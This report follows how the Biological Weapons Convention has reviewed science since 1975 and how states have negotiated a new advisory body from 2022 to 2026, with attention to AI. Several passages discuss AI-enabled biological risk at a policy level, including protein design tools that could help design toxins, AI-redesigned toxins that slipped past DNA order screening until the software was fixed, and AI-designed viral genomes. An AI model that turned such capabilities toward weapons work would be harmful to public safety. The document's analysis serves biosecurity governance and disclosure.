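# The Biological Weapons Convention's five-yearly review of science and technology as a model for AI

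## How the Convention reviewed science from 1975 to 2021

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975 as the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page kept by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists 189 States Parties, or member countries. About every five years they hold a Review Conference to examine how the Convention is working, taking new science into account. They therefore have half a century of experience with the problem of keeping a slow international rule up to date with a fast-changing technology, which governments now face with AI.

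The ban itself needs little updating because Article I does not list forbidden germs or techniques. Under it, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep any biological agent or toxin, however it came about, of a kind or in an amount that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, 2001) explains that this general purpose criterion brings every past, present or future agent within the ban. A laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of it without a peaceful reason. The same words cover a virus assembled from synthetic DNA and one kept in a military freezer in 1972.

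Article I also covers any biological agent or toxin that AI helps to make. It applies to a toxin designed with a large language model or a biological design tool just as it applies to snake venom. A large language model is an AI model trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write computer code and explain laboratory methods in ordinary language. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts or designs molecules, sequences or organisms.

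There is reason to review science even if the ban already covers everything. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) explain that new science can make biological weapons look more useful, undermine export controls, or improve the detection of outbreaks, all without changing the treaty's scope. States Parties have few other ways of noticing such shifts, because the Convention has no verification system. A group of government experts identified 21 possible verification measures in 1992, and negotiators worked on a binding protocol from 1995 until the talks failed in the summer of 2001. The Convention still has annual reports called confidence-building measures, which are voluntary in practice. Fewer than half the States Parties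 submitted them in 2021, according to Saunders (2021) in *Can the Biological Weapons Convention address new biothreats?* The secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, was created only in 2006 and began with three full-time staff.

### Article XII and the five-year interval

Article XII creates the duty to review science. It calls for only one conference, five years after entry into force or earlier if a majority asks, and requires that conference to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". In its summary table, UNODA describes the article as requiring a review every five years, but the treaty text contains no such rule.

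The five-yearly cycle developed through practice, and it nearly did not start. Pearson and Sims (2005), in *Preparing for the BTWC Sixth Review Conference in 2006*, recount that delegates in 1980 disagreed widely over whether to meet again. After hard bargaining they settled on a second conference between 1985 and 1990, if a majority requested it, and they agreed on 1986 only late in 1984. In 1991 the Third Review Conference recommended that conferences take place at least every five years. In 2011 the Seventh changed "recommended" to "decided" (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Consideration of the full range of approaches and options to further strengthen*, 2018).

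| Review Conference | Dates | Time since the previous one began |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3–21 March 1980 | 5 years after entry into force |
| Second | 8–26 September 1986 | 6 years 6 months |
| Third | 9–27 September 1991 | 5 years |
| Fourth | 25 November–6 December 1996 | 5 years 2 months |
| Fifth | 19 November–7 December 2001; resumed 11–22 November 2002 | 5 years |
| Sixth | 20 November–8 December 2006 | 5 years |
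| Seventh | 5–22 December 2011 | 5 years |
| Eighth | 7–25 November 2016 | 4 years 11 months |
| Ninth | Opened 28 November 2022 | 6 years |

The Ninth Review Conference met late, in 2022. Its final document repeats an earlier decision to hold it by 2021. The conference dates also make the record look somewhat better than it was, because the Fifth Review Conference met on time but broke down without a final declaration. Ten years therefore passed between the declaration of 1996 and the next one.

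### One review, step by step

The review of 1996 is the easiest to follow, because Pearson recorded what each country put into it.

The reviews began with a background document on new science, which a preparatory committee requests before each Review Conference. For the first conference, the committee asked the three depositary governments, which hold the treaty's official papers, to provide it. From the second onwards, it asked the secretariat, which draws on what States Parties send in. In 1996 seven States Parties sent contributions, totalling 31 pages and one line; the treaty had 143 States Parties by 2001. The United Kingdom supplied eleven pages, on subjects from vaccines and detection to the microbial control of pests. The United States supplied eight, Sweden six, Cuba three, Switzerland two and Germany one. Finland sent a single line stating that it had made no relevant scientific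 developments.

In the discussion that followed, only two countries proposed text on science for the section on Article I. Chile wanted the declaration to cover the components of biological agents, a broad class of products of living organisms "with a capacity for generating potentially adverse physiological effects", and all developments concerning the human genome. The United States proposed wording close to that of 1991.

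The delegates then negotiated a final declaration by consensus, which meant any single State Party could block agreement. The 1991 declaration had named microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology as fields that gave rise to "apprehensions", and had reaffirmed that Article I applied to them. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) added molecular biology and "any applications resulting from genome studies". It also extended the reaffirmed scope to the components of biological agents. Chile's draft had included both the components and the genome, while the American draft had included neither. Chile had also proposed a broad class of harmful products, which the final declaration omitted.

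That passage was the scientific result of a five-year cycle, and it had some legal value. After 1996 no government could easily argue that a weapon derived from genome research lay outside the ban. Pearson thought the words about components also widened the overlap with the Chemical Weapons Convention to include bioregulators, the substances that control functions of the body. But the passage contains no estimate of how dangerous genome research might become or how soon, and it assigns no tasks. The background papers only informed the diplomats who drafted the text, and no one had to respond to them. The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders makes the same complaint about the whole arrangement in *‘Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…’*, published on his website, The Trench. Article XII calls for a review of science, he argues, but states never created an institution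 or a channel for acting on its conclusions.

The review process was fragile. In spring 2001, 49 specialists and officials from 19 countries met in Prague to go through recent advances field by field and ask whether the 1996 wording still covered them. They suggested mentioning prions (infectious proteins, such as the cause of mad cow disease), biological pest control and the proteome (the full set of proteins an organism makes). In the session on bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological data, participants asked whether change had become too rapid for a conference every five years. Some also worried that bench scientists were becoming dependent on software they did not control. Six months later the Fifth Review Conference collapsed without producing a declaration that could have reflected the group's suggestions or concerns.

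Naming fields individually had an obvious weakness, since someone had to remember to add each new one. A committee paper at the Seventh BWC Review Conference in 2011 instead used a catch-all, applying Article I to advances in all the life sciences and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention", which clearly includes computing. Such wording permanently settles the legal question of whether Article I covers a new field, but leaves open what the new techniques make possible.

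### Proposals for a better review

Governments recognised early that the Convention needed a better way to review science, but none of the following proposals produced a standing body. Argentina proposed a system for the "periodic evaluation" of science at the first Review Conference in 1980. In 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany asked for a group of scientific experts to study developments relevant to compliance. The European Union called for a Scientific Advisory Panel in November 2001, ten days before the Fifth Review Conference broke down. In 2006 twelve Latin American states suggested a flexible mechanism in which government experts would analyse advances in biotechnology.

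By the 2010s the debate had moved on to what form such a body should take. According to Revill and colleagues, Russia proposed a committee of 20 in 2016, with members chosen by the three regional groups of States Parties; Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a forum of 21 in 2019; and the United States and the United Kingdom preferred an open model in which every State Party could nominate experts. A small committee is cheaper, easier to run and better able to build up shared knowledge, but 20 or 25 people cannot cover all of the relevant biology. An open body can cover that range, and some states consider equal participation a matter of principle. However, it costs more, and governments may send diplomats instead of the scientists the work needs.

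The States Parties did agree to talk more often. From 2003 they held annual meetings between Review Conferences, and from 2012 to 2015 science was a standing item on the agenda. They chose the topics in advance. At the 2011 Review Conference, they chose enabling technologies for the 2012 discussion, including "bioinformatics and computational tools" (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Advances in enabling technologies*, 2012).

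In April 2016 the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of science academies, brought together scientists, advisers and officials from 13 countries to discuss how these meetings were going. The faults listed in IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2016) are points that participants raised, and the network did not adopt them as agreed findings. Some of those present thought the meetings useful, because they put scientists and diplomats in one room. The complaints were nevertheless specific:

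- States fixed the topics five years ahead and gave little guidance on how to treat the subtopics, which made it hard to take up a fast-moving advance in time.
- Non-specialists and policy questions took up too much of the discussion, and there was too little real exchange between experts.
- Invited scientists described their fields without saying what the advances meant for the Convention.
- Specific questions from States Parties went unanswered.

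Participants also thought the science was getting too little attention amid the general business of the expert meetings, and someone suggested a separate meeting on science, with its own report.

The States Parties' first attempt to agree on a new programme failed at the Eighth Review Conference in late 2016. According to Zanders's *Staring at disarmament’s Rubik Cube*, published in The Trench, Iran had many passages about future work struck out and then objected to the annex that listed it. A year later, the States Parties agreed on a programme for 2018 to 2020 that gave science its own two-day expert meeting every year. They chose genome editing as the special topic for 2018.

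The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019) records that 96 delegations attended, with three independent experts as guests. They discussed four subjects: recent advances, the management of biological risk, codes of conduct for scientists, and anything else relevant. For each, the report lists who spoke and ends with the same sentence, "Various views were expressed during the consideration of this agenda item." The chair wrote a fuller summary of the discussion, which noted broad support for a more systematic review of science, but the meeting recorded that his paper "had not been agreed and had no status". COVID-19 then delayed the next round, and the Implementation Support Unit held informal webinars from October 2020 to July 2021.

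Annual meetings shortened the wait for a discussion, but they did not solve the problem by themselves because they could not take substantive decisions. As Zanders points out, progress was still possible only every five years. Few states submitted papers, even with more meetings. In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) count only twelve States Parties, plus the Non-Aligned group of mostly developing countries, that submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the Eighth and Ninth Review Conferences. Seven had done so for the 1996 conference alone. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they are little evidence that more meetings drew many more governments into the work.

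### What governments said they wanted in 2021

Revill and colleagues invited all 183 countries that were then States Parties to answer an anonymous UNIDIR survey, and 42 replied. Of these, 39 called a mechanism for reviewing science "important" or "essential". Twenty-three favoured a limited number of participants in the mechanism, and 12 favoured some form of open participation. Each model had supporters among both the Western and the Non-Aligned countries.

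The sample is not representative, as the study acknowledges. More than three quarters of the States Parties did not answer, and the governments that did are probably keener on scientific review than the rest. The size of the majority also matters less than usual because decisions require consensus. One determined opponent can block a proposal, so the three doubters deserve as much attention as the 39 supporters.

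The study quotes two reasons from the doubters, neither of which concerned the quality of scientific advice. One was that a review mechanism made no sense in the "absence of a verification mechanism". The other was that it should wait for an institution to implement Article X, the Convention's provision on sharing biology for peaceful purposes, which many developing countries want to strengthen. Many respondents besides the doubters shared this second concern. Sixteen of 17 Non-Aligned respondents thought that a science review should itself deal with international cooperation, compared with seven of 16 Western respondents. When the Ninth Review Conference decided in 2022 to develop a standing mechanism for science, it made a parallel decision on Article X, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

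## The 2022 decision and a trial review of AI

The Ninth Review Conference ran in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models to a mass audience, on 30 November. That morning, Russian delegates promoted a scientific advisory committee at a side event, according to the programme in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Ninth Review Conference* (2022).

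The conference received 65 working papers. Several concerned the idea of a scientific review body, including papers from Switzerland, Russia and North Macedonia and a joint paper from Canada and Germany. None of the 65 has AI in its title, though some may touch on it in passing. ChatGPT came out too late for any of them to discuss, but AI was already changing biology. In July 2021, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had published the method behind AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

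The Implementation Support Unit again relied on submissions from States Parties for the official background paper on new science. UNODA had also held a two-day science conference in New Delhi that October to prepare for the review. *Scientific and Technological Developments* (2023), UNODA's report of that meeting, highlights synthetic biology, public health responses, neurotechnology and "digitalization" in its overview. The report is dated August 2023, eight months after the Review Conference ended.

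### What the conference decided

The States Parties set up a Working Group, open to all of them, to develop ways of strengthening the Convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The BWC Ninth Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists seven topics for it:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
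- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which concerns help for a state endangered by a breach of the Convention
- organisation, institutions and finance

The conference gave the group 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, about two days a year per topic if divided evenly. It urged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group works by consensus and reports to the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027, or to a special conference if States Parties request one sooner.

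In a separate decision on scientific review, the States Parties decided "to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" that would assess relevant science and advise them. They agreed only to work towards a body, and left the Working Group to recommend what it should be. A single government could therefore block the mechanism at either of two points, when the Working Group adopts its report or when the States Parties decide what to do with it. They used nearly the same words for a mechanism on Article X, but specified that it would be "open to all States Parties", whereas they left the membership of the scientific mechanism unsettled.

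Delegates had discussed much more than this. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil-society network that reports on the meetings, saw the details disappear from successive drafts during the last week. Few governments had opposed the idea in public. In CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), a series of daily reports, Richard Guthrie noted that no opening statement disputed the rapid pace of science, and that almost every statement on the subject favoured some form of continuing review. Iran, though, wanted any review to have "tangible results for developing states". The conference also met in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while Russia was making allegations about biological laboratories there, and consensus was hard to reach on almost anything.

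The States Parties could not agree on a Final Declaration either, so their 2022 meeting ended with a plan to review science better but no agreed statement about the science itself.

### A trial run in Trieste

Scientists tried out the proposed body before governments had settled its design. By 2023 many proposals had converged on a hybrid, in which a body open to experts from all States Parties would gather and discuss information and a smaller group would then study it further. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, and the US National Academies simulated one round of this process, with AI as the subject. The Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, published in spring 2024, records the results.

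The organisers held the "open" stage online on 14 November 2023 to refine the questions for the smaller group. Thirty-eight participants from 32 countries then met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 20 observers online. They heard three briefings, which covered AI and the Convention, uses of AI such as pest monitoring in South Africa, and the abilities and limits of current models. Two groups then answered the same four questions about how AI might help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it might help or harm security. The participants reviewed a draft before they left and later informally endorsed the final text. They did not try to make recommendations.

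The real body would have a harder task than the trial did. The trial's organisers invited everyone who took part, even in the open stage, and under the Chatham House Rule nobody could attribute a remark to the person who made it. No government had to accept any of the report.

The participants singled out protein design as a risk, because the AI methods that help find new medicines might also help someone design toxins. They thought this capability had "immediate relevance" to the Convention and deserved a temporary working group. They were also concerned that AI might make dangerous agents easier to acquire, help hide illicit work, or produce false research papers that mislead governments about a biological threat or another country's compliance. But they warned that excitement about AI could draw attention away from traditional agents, which may still be an easier route to a weapon. They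 knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

The list of benefits was at least as long, and included earlier warning of outbreaks, faster vaccine development, screening of DNA orders and help in tracing the source of an attack. If governments agreed to share their confidence-building reports in a common digital form, AI could summarise them. It could also flag suspicious purchases or publications, though participants doubted that it could establish intent. That is a serious limit because the treaty bans agents according to their purpose.

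The participants listed AI both as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and as something that could widen it. They acknowledged the contradiction and explained that the hopeful claim came from a discussion that had left out the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools. That cost is much of the problem for the governments that care most about Article X.

The participants also stressed that any assessment of an AI capability should account for the step from digital design to physical material. An AI tool can output a sequence or a plan, but making anything from it takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They did not expect laboratory robots to remove the need for skilled staff, since somebody has to program and repair the robots.

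### How the findings aged

Some of the technical statements from Trieste went out of date quickly. The participants had listed "the inability of current models to use reason to develop research questions and hypotheses" among the general limits of AI. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, presented Robin, a system of AI agents that proposed a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. The agents generated the hypotheses, chose the experiments and analysed the data, while people did the bench work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described connecting the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model planned several rounds of experiments, which cut the cost of producing a test protein by about 40%. By then UNIDIR was telling diplomats, in *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), that advanced AI was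 beginning to reshape how biological research is done.

The participants had also noted that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. King's team used genome language models, which learn from long stretches of DNA, so the Trieste statement about *protein* tools may still be true as worded. But a diplomat would probably have taken it to mean that AI could not yet design a virus, and within 19 months that was wrong, at least for a very small one. The Arc Institute had announced Evo, the first of these genome models, on 27 February 2024, the day the Trieste meeting opened.

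Later research supports the choice of protein design as the urgent topic. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders could miss AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The team had warned the software's makers, who improved it before the paper appeared.

The point about physical production also still largely holds. King's team had to build and test its genomes, and most of them failed. Robin depended on people to do the physical work, and GPT-5 depended on a laboratory that Ginkgo had built and staffed. Automation is making it easier to turn a design into material, but that step is still necessary.

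The participants expected some of this. They wrote that certain limits, including the lack of creativity in forming hypotheses, might ease over time, though they did not estimate when. They also thought the main themes of their discussion would stay relevant for at least five years, and so far that looks right, since unequal access, poor data and the need for a laboratory were still issues in 2026. Statements about what models cannot do stay accurate for much less time, perhaps a year or two, so a review body would have to keep rewriting them.

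The participants likewise called for continuous review of AI trends, possibly as a standing item on the new body's agenda. The International Science Council (2025), a global body of scientific organisations, has also urged "continuous, independent expert input" to the Convention. Even the trial was slow to reach governments. The organisers presented it at the United Nations in Geneva on 11 December 2024, more than nine months after Trieste. *BWC*, the InterAcademy Partnership's news item about the event, gives the organisers' count of 26 people in the room and over 50 online.

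### Is five years too slow?

Critics who call a five-yearly review too slow for AI rely on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that AI changes within months, that these changes matter to the Convention, and that governments would act differently if they received advice sooner.

The claim about pace is the best supported. If a capability doubles every six months, it doubles ten times in the five years between Review Conferences and grows about 1,000-fold, compared with fourfold in a single year.

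METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In January 2026 METR estimated that this length had been doubling about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate, it would grow roughly sevenfold in one year and about 16,000-fold in five years.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
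|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's estimate of March 2025, for 2019 to 2025) | about 3-fold | about 380-fold |
| 6 months (illustration) | 4-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 4.3 months (METR's estimate of January 2026) | about 7-fold | about 16,000-fold |

The figures in the five-year column are very uncertain, because a modest change in the doubling time moves the answer from hundreds to many thousands, and nobody knows whether the trend will last five years. It is safer to conclude that a five-year-old assessment would describe a very different technology from the one that exists when delegates read it. A yearly review would help a great deal, though it would still always be somewhat out of date. The Trieste participants thought that any approach to oversight was unlikely to keep pace.

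These figures also do not measure biological risk. METR tests agents on computer work, where an agent can try something, see it fail and try again within minutes. Experiments with living cells are slower because the cells need time to grow. An AI agent that can handle software tasks seven times as long is not necessarily seven times as useful to someone who wants to make a weapon, and it may be no more useful if that person lacks a laboratory.

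So whether the changes matter to the Convention has to be judged on evidence from biology. The bacteriophage genomes and the gaps in DNA screening are enough to show that some of them do, but it is far less clear how much they add to the danger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Working Group on 7 December 2026 that new technologies, including AI, were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Many specialists agree, but that doesn't establish how much easier the means have become to obtain, which is the sort of question a scientific body would be there to answer.

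The claim that earlier advice would change what governments do is the hardest to support. The annual meetings that began in 2003 brought more discussion but few decisions. Ignorance may be part of the reason. Shang, Sheff and Dando (2023) point out in *A key role for scientists in strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* that diplomats rotate often and may know little about the biology, and that the yearly meetings are too short to examine new science properly. Better advice would help with that, but it would not change the position of a government that understands the science and blocks agreement for other reasons.

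Advice can also be useful to governments acting alone. A health ministry can tighten its rules on DNA orders after reading a good report, without consensus in Geneva. The InterAcademy Partnership's (2024) companion report on how the simulation worked includes informing national policy and helping states meet their obligations among the purposes of an advisory mechanism. The makers of DNA screening software acted on a warning from researchers without any Review Conference. If faster advice makes a difference, it will probably affect what national governments and companies do before it affects what the States Parties decide together.

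### What the existing ban leaves open

One reply to the critics is that the Convention has no gap for a faster review to fill, since Article I already covers weapons designed with AI. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, supports this reading of Article I and describes its definition as "resilient and adaptable to technological change".

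But according to the same NTI paper, AI and other advances have significantly increased the risk of misuse, and more non-state actors can now manipulate living things because the equipment is cheaper. A government that knows a weapon is illegal still has to find out who might be able to make one, which tools need safeguards, and whether its screening still works, and the answers change even when the law stays the same.

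The ban is also harder to apply to a tool than to a stockpile. The Trieste participants observed that the components of a bomb or missile are fairly easy to recognise, whereas AI is an enabling tool with many uses. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might use the same model. Article I distinguishes between them by purpose, which an outsider will not see by looking only at the model.

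### A call to start with AI

In UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations*, Cassidy Nelson, director of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urges States Parties to create the Advisory Mechanism and, in the same decision, make the convergence of AI and the life sciences its first broad theme. She does not want the new body to spend another year choosing a subject, because "AI model updates happen in weeks, while our diplomatic cycles take years". Nelson spoke on 26 November 2025 at an online briefing for the Convention's community, which UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) describes.

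Nelson also suggested that governments run an exercise in which AI searches public information and trade data for signs of simulated cheating. They could also count access to secure computing power as assistance under Article X and extend biologists' codes of conduct to AI engineers. At the same briefing, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute, asked that the mechanism's findings reach governments promptly so that they could look for weaknesses in their national systems.

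Fixing the theme in advance would save time, and AI is broad enough that the choice is unlikely to look dated by the first meeting. But that breadth also makes AI difficult to review. In Trieste, participants spent two days on the whole of AI, produced a long list, and generally agreed that a smaller group should take up selected questions. Nelson's theme would also need to be narrowed, and protein design is a sensible place to start.

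## The draft advisory body and its negotiation, 2024 to December 2026

The Advisory Mechanism that Nelson wanted to start with AI was still a draft when the Working Group's last scheduled session opened in December 2026. The group's Chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, set out a full design in its draft report of October 2025. Delegates have revised it many times since, most recently as Rev.7, dated 27 August 2026. This section describes the October 2025 design and the changes recorded in the 2026 talks.

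### Who would do what

The Advisory Mechanism would have two permanent bodies. The larger, the Review Group, could have up to 189 members, because every State Party could nominate one expert in a relevant field. It would meet for four days a year to make a first, general assessment of each topic. The smaller Reporting Committee would have up to 25 experts, whom the Review Conference would appoint from candidates nominated by governments. The committee would study the same topics in two three-day meetings and write a report with findings and recommendations. Members of both bodies would serve as individual experts, generally for three years, renewable once.

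For questions that need more specialised knowledge, such as what protein design tools can do, the Reporting Committee could recommend a temporary working group of no more than 15 people, including outsiders. States Parties would have to approve the group and its task through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a government objects before a deadline. The group would also need funding. Its list of members would then go through a second silence procedure, giving governments two chances to object. In February 2026 delegates were still arguing about how to create these groups, and they agreed on a paragraph about them only in August.

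The Review Conference would set broad themes by consensus. The annual Meeting of States Parties could then assign specific topics within a theme, which both the experts and the governments could propose. Choosing topics annually partly answers scientists' 2016 complaint about topics fixed five years ahead. Under a theme of AI and biology, governments could move from protein design one year to automated laboratories the next, but they could not easily move to a topic outside the theme.

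The mechanism could only advise. The draft gives it no "decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy" and does not require governments to respond to its recommendations. Governments would at least receive advice, but, as Zanders had noted of the old reviews, nobody would have to act on the science.

The two permanent bodies would together need ten meeting days a year. States Parties' regular contributions to the Convention would pay for the meetings and for the Reporting Committee's members to attend. The draft does not fund attendance by experts in the Review Group, so their governments would presumably have to pay. It originally allowed those experts to take part online, but in August 2026 delegates accepted a sentence proposed by Russia under which both bodies would meet in person in Geneva. South Korea managed to keep informal online meetings for the Reporting Committee. If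 governments have to cover the cost of travel to Geneva, the right to nominate an expert is less useful to poor countries.

The draft is inconsistent about staff. The annex on the Advisory Mechanism gives the Implementation Support Unit three new full-time posts to support the mechanism. Another annex also creates three new posts, bringing the unit to seven people, but under that annex the new staff would also support the proposed Article X mechanism and take on several other new tasks. If these are the same three people, the scientific work will get only part of their time.

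The October 2025 draft also leaves a gap in the Reporting Committee's membership. It draws members from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies" and military organisations, but does not mention the computing industry, where many of the people who know the most capable AI models work. A temporary working group could include these experts or invite them to its meetings, and they already reach diplomats informally. UNODA's programme for the August 2026 session lists a 45-minute briefing, held before the morning's negotiations, by people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on what current systems can do that bears on biological risk.

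### How long an answer would take

The yearly cycle in the October 2025 draft begins with the Meeting of States Parties, normally held in December. The Review Group meets within 90 days, by about mid-March. The Reporting Committee then holds its two meetings, and its report goes to the next Meeting of States Parties. For example, if governments assign protein design as a topic in December 2028, they can discuss the experts' report in December 2029.

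The wait could nearly double if a tool were released just after an annual meeting. If a company released a powerful biological design tool in January 2029, governments could assign it as a topic in December 2029 and would have the report in December 2030, 23 months after the release. If the length of software task that AI agents can complete kept doubling at METR's estimated rate of once every 4.3 months, it would grow about 40-fold in that time.

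| What happens | Report reaches the annual meeting | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Governments assign a topic in December 2028 | December 2029 | 12 months |
| A new tool appears in January 2029 and a Review Group member adds it to the agenda by March | December 2029 | 11 months |
| A new tool appears in January 2029 and governments assign it at their next meeting | December 2030 | 23 months |
| Governments approve and fund a temporary working group | The first annual meeting after it finishes | Depends on its deadline |

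The experts could do much to speed up the process. Any member may add an item to their own body's agenda if it falls within that body's mandate. A tool released in April would come too late for the Review Group's meeting, but a member of the Reporting Committee could still raise it. Colleagues might object that the committee is supposed to study the same topics as the Review Group. A temporary working group could start at any time of year once it had approval and money. The secretariat may also post findings online and send them to national contact points, so a health ministry might not have to wait until December to read them.

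This calendar nearly lost its annual report in August 2026. According to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a transcript of the talks on 18 August, a paragraph on the annual reports contained the words "for consideration by the Review Conference" in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets, and nobody objected. Several delegations had thought he was deleting the words inside them too, but they had accepted that experts would write annual reports for a conference that meets every five years.

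The United Kingdom protested that saving up five reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". South Korea, France, Germany, Panama and Spain also wanted to undo the change, and Singapore asked for annual reporting. Russia replied that Article XII makes the Review Conference the place to consider new science. Cuba and Iran would not accept reports to the annual meeting, and Iran wanted the committee's work to pass through the Review Group to the Review Conference.

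A small group led by Pakistan settled the matter the next day. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the Review Group would report to States Parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. The compromise kept annual advice but does not shorten the 23-month wait.

It also leaves some room for delay. A report to "States Parties" can reach every government without any meeting having to discuss it, and Meyer had recommended that phrase because it avoided the argument about the annual meeting. The order of the experts' meetings could also cause delay. Germany pointed out that the Review Group might meet before the Reporting Committee had finished. If the committee's findings had to go back through the group, a report completed in autumn might wait until the following spring.

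### Two years of drafting

Meyer had first hoped to set up the mechanism well before the end of the Working Group's mandate. His 2024 proposal already included the Review Group and a 25-member Reporting Committee, and CBW Events reported at the time that delegates thought it more mature than the plan for Article X. The fifth session opened in an optimistic mood on 2 December 2024, with Meyer telling delegates that "procrastination is the ally of stagnation." After a week he circulated a plan to establish both mechanisms with provisional mandates, according to an account on the Longterm Wiki. The session ended on 13 December without establishing either.

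In 2025 the Working Group turned to drafting a complete report on all seven of its topics. Delegates saw a first combined text in August. In December they began reading a new 29-page version, and by the end of the fourth day's main meeting, with one day left, they had reached page 15, as CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025) records. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the session closed without a final report and that Meyer announced another session for February 2026. The extra week came out of the two weeks planned for August.

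At the February session, negotiators settled who would pay for the experts. They also provisionally agreed on four linked paragraphs elsewhere in the text, but CBW Events described the progress on the session's last day as modest.

By then the secretariat was marking the draft in colours, with green for text agreed in a formal meeting and yellow for text agreed only in informal talks. On the first morning of the August session, a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others followed, although formal agreement on yellow text should have been routine. Meyer adjourned early and told everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. The talks moved faster once small groups took over the hardest subjects, but some delegations had only one person available and could not follow every group.

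At the end of that week, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. This figure doesn't show how difficult the remaining text will be to agree. Delegates also accept each paragraph only *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole document. If they do not, according to CBW Events, no government has to keep to what it accepted along the way.

Governments used this freedom as leverage. On 18 August Russia declined to approve several paragraphs on the Advisory Mechanism until others approved paragraph 16 of a different annex. One of the paragraphs Russia held up would only have given the Review Conference a list of up to ten replacement experts. When delegations tried to restore brackets they had removed from a paragraph by mistake, Russia said the rest of that paragraph should then lose its agreed status too.

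### What governments still disputed

The sharpest disagreement about the Advisory Mechanism was over consensus. Under the October 2025 draft, all its bodies would adopt their reports by consensus, but the reports would include "different and any minority views". Experts who disagreed could have their objections printed, which should make them less likely to block a report. But a determined expert could still hold up a report on AI, whatever the evidence. The draft also does not require a report to state how many experts support each view, so readers could have trouble telling whether an objection came from one expert or half the committee.

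Meyer set the question aside for most of the August session, and delegates approved some paragraphs with the words "by consensus" in brackets. The question came back on the last afternoon, when Pakistan presented new wording for part of the decision that would create the mechanism. Russia wanted brackets around the entire paragraph because it considered all of it linked to the principle of consensus, while Germany wanted them only around "by consensus". Pakistan withdrew the new wording, according to the United Nations transcript of 21 August.

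Meyer also kept the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties out of the main debate. The argument about reports involved an older dispute, which CBW Events had noted in 2024, over whether any meeting except the Review Conference can take decisions. If the annual meeting cannot, it may be unable to assign a new topic, and the yearly cycle would depend on topics the Review Conference chose in advance.

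Governments also disagreed about who the experts should be. Niger asked for text "reflecting equitable geographical representation", because the existing phrase, "with due reflection of", required only an effort. African, Latin American and Asian delegations supported the change. Uganda's delegate said that his country has many disease outbreaks and that he would be shocked if experts discussed them without anyone from the places affected. The United States wanted no reference to geography or gender and was the only country that refused to join a consensus on the point. Most speakers wanted the phrase "gender balance", while Iran and Russia preferred "equal opportunities for participation of men and women".

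The debate about conflicts of interest was longer. Under a draft paragraph, each member of the Reporting Committee and the temporary working groups would declare any activity that could affect their impartiality. France thought this would help keep scientific discussion from becoming another exchange of national positions. Canada, Germany, Australia, the United Kingdom, Panama, Peru, Poland and the United States also supported some form of declaration. Russia argued that a government's nomination was a sufficient guarantee, and that groundless accusations could be used to stop experts from working. Cuba thought nobody could check the declarations. India suggested making them voluntary, which Panama said would undermine the mechanism.

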